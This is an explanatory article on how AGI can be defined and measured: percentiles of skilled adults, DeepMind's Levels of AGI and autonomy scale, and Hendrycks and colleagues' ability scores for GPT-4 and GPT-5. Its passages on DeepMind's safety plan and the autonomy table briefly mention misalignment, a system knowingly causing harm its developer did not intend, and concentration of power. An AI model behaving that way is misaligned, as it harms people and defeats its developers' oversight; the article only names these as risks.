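# Defining AGI by human percentiles across digital tasks, and the dispute over a single threshold

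## What a claim of human-level AI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A claim that someone has built it usually amounts to saying that a system is better than most people at most tasks. To be testable, the claim has to specify which tasks and which people it refers to, under what conditions the people and the system did the work, and how many tasks count as "most". Two experts can accept every test result for a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they make different assumptions about these details.

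A percentile means very little without a stated reference population, the group of people with whom an AI system is compared. The percentile is the share of that group whose performance the system equals or exceeds. Suppose an examiner asks an AI system and a thousand adults in an English town to translate a Portuguese lease into English. Sixty of the adults read Portuguese. The system does better than all 940 who do not and thirty of the sixty who do, so it stands at the 97th percentile of adults but at the 50th percentile of adults who read Portuguese. If ten of the sixty translate for a living and the system does better than one of them, it stands at the 10th percentile of professional translators.

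The people's translations form a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a sample of people on the same task under stated conditions. The conditions also affect the figures, since more of the sixty will beat the system if they have a dictionary and an afternoon than if they have only ten minutes. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against human abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask that people and systems be given the same instructions, response format and external tools. That is harder than it sounds, because an AI system comes with a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester credited OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with learning during a test, but added that the result had needed a special memory-optimising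 harness from OpenAI.

Translating one lease can't show generality. The examiner needs a task set, a list of tasks with a weight for each. Suppose she adds a month's bookkeeping, a summary of a long report and a broken spreadsheet to repair, and compares the system each time with adults who have the relevant skill. It reaches the 50th percentile in translation, the 20th in bookkeeping, the 90th in summarising and the 96th in spreadsheet repair. She then needs a combining rule to turn the four results into one verdict. She could use the mean, which is 64, the minimum, which is 20, or the share of tasks at or above the median, which is three in four. She also needs a threshold, a stated level at which she will call the system AGI. If the threshold is the 50th percentile, the system passes on the mean, passes if most tasks must reach it, and fails if every task must.

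### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about the danger of an arms race in molecular nanotechnology, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). He meant AI that equals or surpasses the brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His test was whether such a system could replace people in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He did not require it to be conscious or to work like a brain. He also expected AI to evolve through odd and uneven forms, "bypassing human equivalence", which suggests that he did not envisage a day when a machine would equal a person. Burnell and colleagues quote his definition without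 the words "industrial or military", which specify the set of tasks.

The term in use today arose separately, from the search for a book title. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel (2011) writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues date the suggestion to 2001 and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the name suited researchers who felt their field had narrowed to single feats such as Deep Blue's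 chess victory over Garry Kasparov. Goertzel decided against the older phrase "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also had doubts about "general", since any real system will solve some kinds of problem better than others.

The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve new ones. It doesn't compare machines with people, but Legg later did. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that an AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. He would want a broad suite of tests rather than a single one, and then a search by sceptics for things that people can typically do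 and the machine cannot. If they found none, he would accept that the machine was probably an AGI.

Companies and journalists most often quote the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI published the charter in April 2018, and The Next Web reported on it at the time in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). A 2024 page on OpenAI's website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, instead uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves almost everything unspecified. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but gave no definition.

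| Definition | Which tasks | Which people | What conditions | How many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Industrial and military operations | Whoever would otherwise do the job; skill not stated | Open | "Essentially any" |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Complex problems, including new ones | No comparison | Autonomous self-control | "A variety" |
| Legg, in the interview | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | People in general | Open | All that determined testers can find |
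| OpenAI, 2018 | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | High autonomy | "Most" |

All four definitions are vaguest about which people they mean. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that "humans" in a definition like OpenAI's could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average over everyone, or even humanity working together. These readings set vastly different standards. The average adult cannot audit a company or read an X-ray, so beating the average adult at skilled work is almost no achievement, while beating the best auditor and the best radiologist would be superhuman. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by percentiles of skilled adults, and places Legg's definition at the median and OpenAI's at the 99th percentile. Legg has since split his term in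 two to deal with the difficulty. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole human range, up to new scientific theories and symphonies.

The word "most" in OpenAI's definition is also vague, because OpenAI does not say whether to count occupations, hours or wages. The three would give different answers in an economy where a few professions earn a great deal. Fletcher and Khan describe a more definite rule proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would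 say that "transformative AI" has arrived, a term he prefers to AGI. Morris and colleagues decline to set a required share, though they expect it to be very high but below 100 per cent, reasonably arguing that no human is competent at everything either.

### Why most definitions leave out physical work

Early ideas of a generally intelligent machine included manual work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots fell short of these expectations and had trouble with doorknobs and laundry. This fits Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988 that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Mitchell told Scientific American that as this difficulty became clear, common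 definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the Internet.

Morris and colleagues also defend the exclusion of physical tasks on principle, though that history makes it look like a retreat. They hold that physical ability adds to a system's generality but should not be a precondition for it, and they note that robotics lags behind the rest of AI. If the definition required physical ability, a system that could already do the work of lawyers and programmers would not count as AGI until robotics caught up. They allow that a system may need a body to learn some of what cognitive tasks require. Embodiment would then matter for reaching AGI but still not be part of the definition.

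OpenAI's wording doesn't clearly limit AGI to cognitive tasks, since roofing and plumbing are also economically valuable work. A guest on Science Friday nonetheless took the company's goal to cover only cognitive tasks, leaving plumbing to people. Morris and colleagues read it the same way, citing OpenAI's closure of its robotics research division in 2021. Under this reading, a system could qualify as AGI by outperforming people at most desk work, even if it fell well short of outperforming them at most paid work.

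Restricting a claim to cognitive tasks is also slightly different from restricting it to digital tasks, which are those a person can do entirely through a computer. A nurse who judges at the bedside that a patient is getting worse is doing cognitive work, but much of what she relies on never appears on a screen. Digital tasks are probably popular in tests partly because an examiner can give them to people and to software in the same form.

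### Three questions about the line

Filling all four blanks does not settle whether ability is continuous, whether anyone can draw a precise line on it, or whether crossing that line matters. People arguing about AGI often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, though the answers are independent. Age is continuous, but the law draws an exact line at eighteen, and crossing it matters because it brings rights, even though no special physical change happens that day. Frailty is also continuous, and doctors may disagree about where it begins, but it matters a good deal to anyone planning a hospital.

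There is little dispute that intelligence is a matter of degree. Burnell and colleagues treat it as continuous and multidimensional. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, treats both generality (how many tasks a system can do) and capability (how well it does each) as continuous scales, and concedes that the point at which a system is general enough to be called AGI is arbitrary. He still thinks human level is a natural place to draw the line, which is consistent because an arbitrary cut-off can be useful.

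People disagree about AGI once they have to define it precisely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, says the problem has grown because AI is jagged, far above people on some tasks and below them on others. One definition may therefore be met years before the next. If AI had improved smoothly from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, the rival definitions might all have been met at about the same time.

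A blurred threshold does not make AGI unimportant. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do think AGI is unimportant as a marker, but for a different reason. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, they accept that nobody agrees on a definition but say that this misses the point, since a truly momentous change ought to be obvious when it comes. They argue that AGI marks no break in what AI systems are like or in how they affect the world, so a company's announcement of it would give nobody a reason to act. On their view, AGI is a threshold but not a milestone, if a milestone is a threshold whose crossing people can recognise and have reason to respond to. Using a graded scale does not commit anyone to this view either. Morris and colleagues reject a single endpoint but write that a system at the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks "may precipitate rapid societal change".

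The main positions differ in which of these questions they put first. Morris and colleagues replace the single endpoint with a series of levels. Burnell and colleagues prefer a cognitive profile that compares each ability separately with the human distribution, while *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, offers a quantified standard based on human cognitive abilities. Legg and Todd keep one threshold and put it at human level. The forum post *AGI is Here* argues that current models already qualify as a "minimum viable AGI", and Forrester makes a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra using its own criteria. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such threshold is a milestone because, in the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, AI's effects depend on long-term diffusion, the slow spread of a technology through firms and institutions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general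 intelligence exists in people or machines. Toner thinks the term has come to mean so many things that it is now almost useless.

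## Levels of AGI set by percentiles of skilled adults

When Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind released their proposal in 2023, some experts saw "sparks" of AGI in the newest language models, others expected machines to outperform people broadly within about a decade, and a few thought AGI had already arrived. These views contradict one another if AGI is a single threshold, but they may all be right on a graded scale, since each expert may have a different level in mind. The proposal therefore grades a system on how well it performs compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and on how wide a range of tasks it performs that well. Morris and colleagues published it as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

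### The six principles

The authors examined nine existing tests and definitions of AGI and drew from them six principles that they think any definition should satisfy.

"Levels of AGI" argues that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. Like Alan Turing, the paper treats whether a machine really thinks as a separate question. It rejects his imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, because the game mostly shows how easily people are fooled and because language models already pass some versions of it. The paper's definition doesn't require consciousness, since scientists have no agreed way to detect it. It also doesn't require a likeness to the brain, since the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, succeeded without learning as people do.

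A definition should also cover performance and generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics in several languages and do many kinds of tasks. Morris and colleagues answer that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably has breadth but not enough skill.

The third principle limits the tasks to cognitive ones, for the reasons given in the previous section, but adds metacognitive tasks, which concern a system's grasp of its own abilities. The main examples are learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. The paper treats learning as essential because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it.

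Under the fourth principle, a system counts as AGI once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if no one has deployed it. Suppose a company builds a system that could do most office jobs but keeps it in the laboratory for legal reasons. Under a definition that required AI to have replaced workers, this system would not count as AGI until the company released it.

The fifth principle is ecological validity, which means that test tasks should resemble real tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons. This may mean giving up some tests that are easy to mark automatically. The principle is hard to reconcile with judging systems by their potential, as the example of the image generator DALL-E 2 shows. "Levels of AGI" rates it Expert in theory but suggests it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that bring out its best work. The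 paper concludes that tests should approximate performance in ordinary use. A system could then have one rating for its potential and a lower one for ordinary use, and anyone quoting a rating would need to specify which.

The last principle is to define stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint. Each stage would have its own tests, and researchers would identify the risks that arise there and the ways of working with AI that suit it. Rival definitions of AGI can also correspond to different stages. The claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig fits the lowest level of general AI. Mustafa Suleyman's proposed test, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, fits the median level, as does Legg's definition.

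### How the matrix works

The matrix has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. A narrow system does a clearly limited task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowd workers |
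| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional, formerly "Virtuoso" | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
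| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; the authors call this artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

From the Competent level up, the percentile refers only to adults who have the relevant skill. "Levels of AGI" would compare a system's written English with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Without this restriction, a system could score highly just because most people have never learned the task, as with the Portuguese lease. A Competent rating for translation means that the system is at least as good as the median translator, which is much closer to what a client would want to know.

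"Levels of AGI" doesn't always follow its own rule of comparing systems with people who have the relevant skill. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system's images are better than most people could draw, but DALL-E 2 might have done worse against illustrators. The definition of the Superhuman level doesn't need to mention skill, since the best person at a task has the skill by definition. This level is harder to measure because no practical sample is sure to include that person. Burnell and colleagues point out that it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a sample's maximum.

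One system can reach different levels on different tasks, and its overall rating depends on the level it reaches on most of them. It earns the general rating for a level if it meets that level's percentile (50, 90 or 99) on at least a required share of the tasks. Suppose a system performs at the 60th percentile on eighty-five of a hundred tasks, above the 99th on ten and at the 20th on five. It is a Competent AGI if the required share is 95 per cent or less. The ten outstanding results don't bring it near an Expert rating, and they can't make up for the five poor ones because the rule doesn't average scores. "Levels of AGI" recommends that developers list this mixture of levels in a model card, the document that describes a model to its users.

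The matrix is coarse in two places. The Emerging level has no percentile, so it presumably runs from novice to just below the median practitioner, a range that covers most of what a person learns in training for a job. Generality has only two columns, although the authors define it as the breadth of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, which is a matter of degree. Two systems that reached the Expert standard on 5 per cent and 40 per cent of tasks would both lack the Expert AGI rating, and the matrix would not show the difference between them.

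### The 2023 ratings and what has happened since

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall. They called their ratings approximate because there was no standard set of tasks for testing the models. The news site VentureBeat, reporting on the paper's first version, also listed reasoning and planning among the weak areas.

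These ratings are now dated, and DeepMind does not appear to have repeated the exercise for named models. A later version of the paper renames Level 4 but keeps the September 2023 date and still lists every general level from Competent upwards as not yet achieved. The closest thing to an update is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper on what might follow AGI, with Legg among its authors. It uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI and describes current models as already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", which implies that they remain below Level 2. However, this is a passing remark that the paper does not back with test results.

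The same paper describes how far AI has come on individual tasks. Mathematics was a weak point in 2023, but Genewein and colleagues cite an AI run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They also cite the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. If these systems and the chatbots of 2023 all belong in the Emerging row, the overall rating doesn't reflect most of the progress between them. The rating would still be correct by its own rule, which is based on performance across most tasks, however impressive the best results are.

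DeepMind's use of the terms has also changed. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as "median human-level on most 'cognitive' tasks" and equate this with Competent AGI, dropping the requirement that the humans be skilled. Their bar for superintelligence is much higher than the top level of Morris and colleagues' matrix, where a system outperforms every individual. They want a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. They add that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, although it would fall below the matrix's Superhuman row.

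Readers have also found the labels confusing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues classed current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and said they had not reached any level of genuine AGI. Morris and colleagues did give language models that rating for a subset of tasks, but their overall rating was Emerging AGI. That label is confusing because it contains the term AGI, even though they think Competent AGI comes closest to what most people have meant by the term. Someone could quote the 2023 ratings as evidence either that AGI had arrived or that it had not.

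In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked whether several families of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported it; the approach that grades depth and breadth separately, as DeepMind's levels do, did not. The evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another assessor might reach a different result.

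### A separate scale for autonomy

OpenAI's charter includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues instead put autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how a person and an AI system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Ability likely to make it workable | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None | None beyond those that already exist |
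| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | People treating AI as human, rapid societal change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
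| 5: Agent | The AI acts with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

"Levels of AGI" rates ability and autonomy on separate scales because greater ability makes more autonomy possible but not necessarily needed or wise. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may want to drive to learn, to take a licence exam or to enjoy themselves, and they may have to when the sensors fail. Designers of AI systems have a similar choice. A company could use the same highly capable system only to check documents or let it run a department, and the risks would differ. According to the paper, the higher autonomy levels will probably work well only if the system has particular metacognitive skills as well as general ability. The paper's definition of an Agent also assumes that the system acts as people intend and knows when to consult them.

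Morris and colleagues' forecasts of which ability would unlock which kind of autonomy now look doubtful. In 2023 they listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked and thought they would probably need Exceptional AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that AI companies now offer agents, which OpenAI defines as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". These products may not meet the stricter definition of an Agent. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, which suggests that the agents still needed supervision. Either way, developers were giving systems considerable independence well before the systems had the ability that Morris and colleagues had expected this to require. A single scale that assumed ability and autonomy rise together would have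 hidden this.

### Exceptional AGI in DeepMind's safety plan

DeepMind has used the levels in its own planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out the company's approach to preventing harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. It focuses on misuse, where a person deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. Shah, Irpan and colleagues also renamed Level 4 from Virtuoso to Exceptional, which they thought was a better description, and Morris and colleagues later adopted the change.

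The plan is designed for Exceptional AGI, a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It therefore covers agents, advanced reasoning and some forms of AI-driven AI research, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. Morris and colleagues had named Exceptional AGI and ASI as the levels where many of the most extreme risks were most likely to emerge. The planners needed a level well above the human median but below superintelligence, so a single threshold at the median would not have worked.

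Shah and colleagues use "short timelines" to mean that someone develops Exceptional AGI before the end of the decade, which they consider plausible. They therefore favour safety measures that developers could add at short notice to current methods of building AI, and set aside more basic research that might take many years.

The level is less useful for deciding what to do about a particular model. Shah and colleagues say they can't identify one level of ability at which the risks will appear, because different harms depend on different abilities, and they use Exceptional AGI partly as an illustration. For misuse, they test a model for specific dangerous abilities and match safeguards to the results. A model could be mediocre at most tasks and still be good enough at hacking to need tight restrictions.

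Morris and colleagues warned that a system which acquired strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning skills might be dangerous. An overall level would not show which came first. Not every risk grows with ability, however. They expect Expert AGI to threaten more jobs than Emerging AGI but to make fewer mistakes in the tasks people give it.

### What the proposal leaves open

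The most obvious gap is that *q*, the required share of tasks in the rule above, has no fixed value. Morris and colleagues refer variously to "most" tasks, "the majority" of a future benchmark and "a very high percentage". A system that passed 60 per cent would satisfy the first two phrases and fail the third. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory regardless of the other results. They treat these as research questions that many disciplines and organisations need to settle, which is a fair reason for one company not to decide alone. Until the questions are settled, the levels can't be used to classify a system near a boundary.

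"Levels of AGI" proposes a living benchmark, with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. The paper does not supply the benchmark itself. The benchmark would include open-ended and interactive tasks, which are harder to mark but closer to real work. Testers could show that a system had not reached a level by searching for its failures, as Legg suggested. Once a system has passed most of the benchmark at a given level, including tasks that the testers have added, the paper assumes that any remaining failures are too specialised to matter in practice.

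A living benchmark would be harder for developers to train for than a fixed exam, but its results would also be harder to compare over time. If testers add tasks that current models fail, a system may lose a rating without getting worse. Someone has to decide which additions are fair, and DeepMind has an interest in the result. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition isn't false because an interested company wrote it, but that this does count against it as a public standard, much as people would distrust a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Who may certify and revise the standard therefore matters as much as which tasks it includes.

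DeepMind has made some progress on measurement, but in March 2026 it was still far from a finished test. Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, describe the levels as a first step and propose cognitive profiles based on a different group, adults with at least an upper secondary education. They find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition and learning, two abilities that the original proposal treats as essential to generality. In March 2026 they also announced that DeepMind had launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

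In response to the concern that five thresholds may cause more disputes than one, Morris and colleagues compare their scale to the levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International, which gave regulators and carmakers a common vocabulary for partly automated cars. In the original abstract, they said they hoped the AGI levels would be similarly useful.

The comparison with driving levels suits the autonomy scale better than the performance scale. The driving levels describe how a person and a car share the driving, and some of the boundaries change what the person has to do. At Level 2 the driver must keep supervising the car, while at Level 3 the driver may stop supervising under certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. No such change happens when a system moves from the 89th to the 90th percentile of skilled translators. The performance cut-offs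 are round numbers, like the boundaries between exam grades. Exam grades are still useful if candidates sit comparable papers and examiners agree on a pass mark, but the AGI levels don't yet have comparable tests or an agreed pass mark.

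## Scores and profiles across cognitive abilities

Psychologists have measured memory, reasoning and other mental abilities in people for more than a century, and some AI researchers now propose giving machines the same kinds of tests. These researchers would judge a system's generality by the range of its abilities rather than the range of jobs it can do. The list of abilities is much shorter than any list of jobs, and it may help explain failures. For example, if a system books impossible train connections and also abandons long programming projects halfway, a planning test might show that both failures come from the same weakness.

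The most detailed proposal is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means generality and proficiency means performance. The standard is what well-educated individuals can commonly do, not their combined knowledge. They call this human-level AI and distinguish it from "economy-level AI", which could replace human workers. They argue that economic value is a poor sign of general intelligence because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions.

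### Ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence

The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests mainly on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at continuing a series of numbers also tend to be good at completing a pattern of shapes, and psychologists infer that the two tests draw on a common ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, with broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning. By the 2000s, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time had moved towards designs based on the theory. Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop it, is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

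Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities from the theory and give each ten points out of 100. A system that scores 100 counts as AGI. The weights are equal because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. Among people, reasoning about unfamiliar problems strongly predicts results on other cognitive tests, which might justify giving it more weight, but the same may not be true of AI.

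The scoring of on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve problems that habit and stored knowledge can't solve alone, shows how the method works.

| Component | Points available | Standard for full points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, in words and in pictures | 0 | 2 |
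| Theory of mind | 2 | 87.5% on one test and 85.4% on another | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 90% on each of two tests | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 | 0 |

A Raven's matrix is a grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and find the missing piece. The researchers keep two private sets of these puzzles, each in a verbal and a visual version, and average a system's percentile over the two sets. For each version, a system gets no points below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile up to the 90th, and two points from the 90th up.

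Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe. In one example, Mary carries a sealed can of mouldy crisps to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 scored zero on the card-sorting test, in which the player sorts cards by a hidden rule, is told only "right" or "wrong", and has to adapt when the rule changes without warning.

Induction is the only component of the five that uses percentile bands. The pass marks for deduction and theory of mind come from average human accuracy. Elsewhere, a system earns points for science by getting the top grade in American school examinations, which is often at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take them. For fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, it only has to match a typical well-educated adult. The score therefore adds up results based on several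 standards and several groups of people.

Pass marks also hide some progress. To earn the four points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), a system must, without searching the Internet, give false answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in the SimpleQA test. Cutting a model's rate of false answers from 40 per cent to 6 would make it far more reliable but would not change its score.

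### The results for GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4, released in 2023, 27 points and GPT-5, released in 2025, 57.

| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
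| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency, avoiding hallucinations | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
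| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 was uneven. Reasoning and mathematics account for 13 of the points, and vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, account for another ten. Three abilities didn't improve. GPT-5's total is about twice GPT-4's, but the totals don't show that GPT-5 had perfect scores in two abilities and zero in another.

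That zero is for long-term memory storage. In a typical test, the examiner gives the system a new 3,000-word short story, exposes it to the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, and then asks about the plot in a new session. Other tests use a phone number, a set of faces, or an instruction about how the user likes to sign emails. The system isn't allowed to look anything up. Hendrycks and colleagues call the weakness a form of "amnesia", since a user has to explain the same background again in every session. *Continual Learning*, a commentary on the scores, argues that this gap makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. That seems too strong, since people can make a rough forecast without knowing when researchers will solve a problem. But uncertainty about when they will solve this one does make extending the line from 27 to 57 a poor method.

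The paper also describes how developers work around such weaknesses. They can give a model a very large context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and paste in everything it needs to "remember". They can also connect it to a search engine so it relies less on its own recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. Long contexts take a lot of computing power, and in their view the method fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated background. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. By that reasoning the total score is misleading, and they recommend publishing the ten individual scores alongside it.

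These results are a year old. In August 2026 the project's website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57 is not an estimate for 2026 models. In 2025 the authors thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. Other people could update the scores, because the paper specifies tasks instead of a fixed test and invites readers to grade models themselves with the best tests available at the time. The definition should therefore go out of date more slowly than a single benchmark, but two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

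A score of 100 would be harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. Few graduates could pass exams in several sciences, solve competition algebra, reach the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices and also judge musical patterns. A system could therefore score below 100 and still be more versatile than most well-educated adults.

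The score also does not measure danger or economic effect. The paper lists other kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can run sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure, AI that can do all AI research without people, and AI that makes human labour obsolete.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Five months later, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a similar approach with no total and no threshold. They cite Hendrycks's paper among earlier efforts that, in their view, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own list has ten "faculties", which they draw from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science generally instead of from one theory. Eight are basic:

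- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting an impulse and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The list overlaps only partly with Hendrycks's. DeepMind treats metacognition and attention as separate faculties, but Hendrycks has no separate heading for either. Mathematics makes up a tenth of his total score but is not a separate faculty in DeepMind's list. Speed is also missing from DeepMind's list. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it, but point out that it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

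In the proposed procedure, testers first give a system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. They should also vary in difficulty and format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the faculty. An independent body should check both the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate the percentage of that sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, and the ten percentages form its profile.

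Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system that falls below the human median on at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before concluding much from this.

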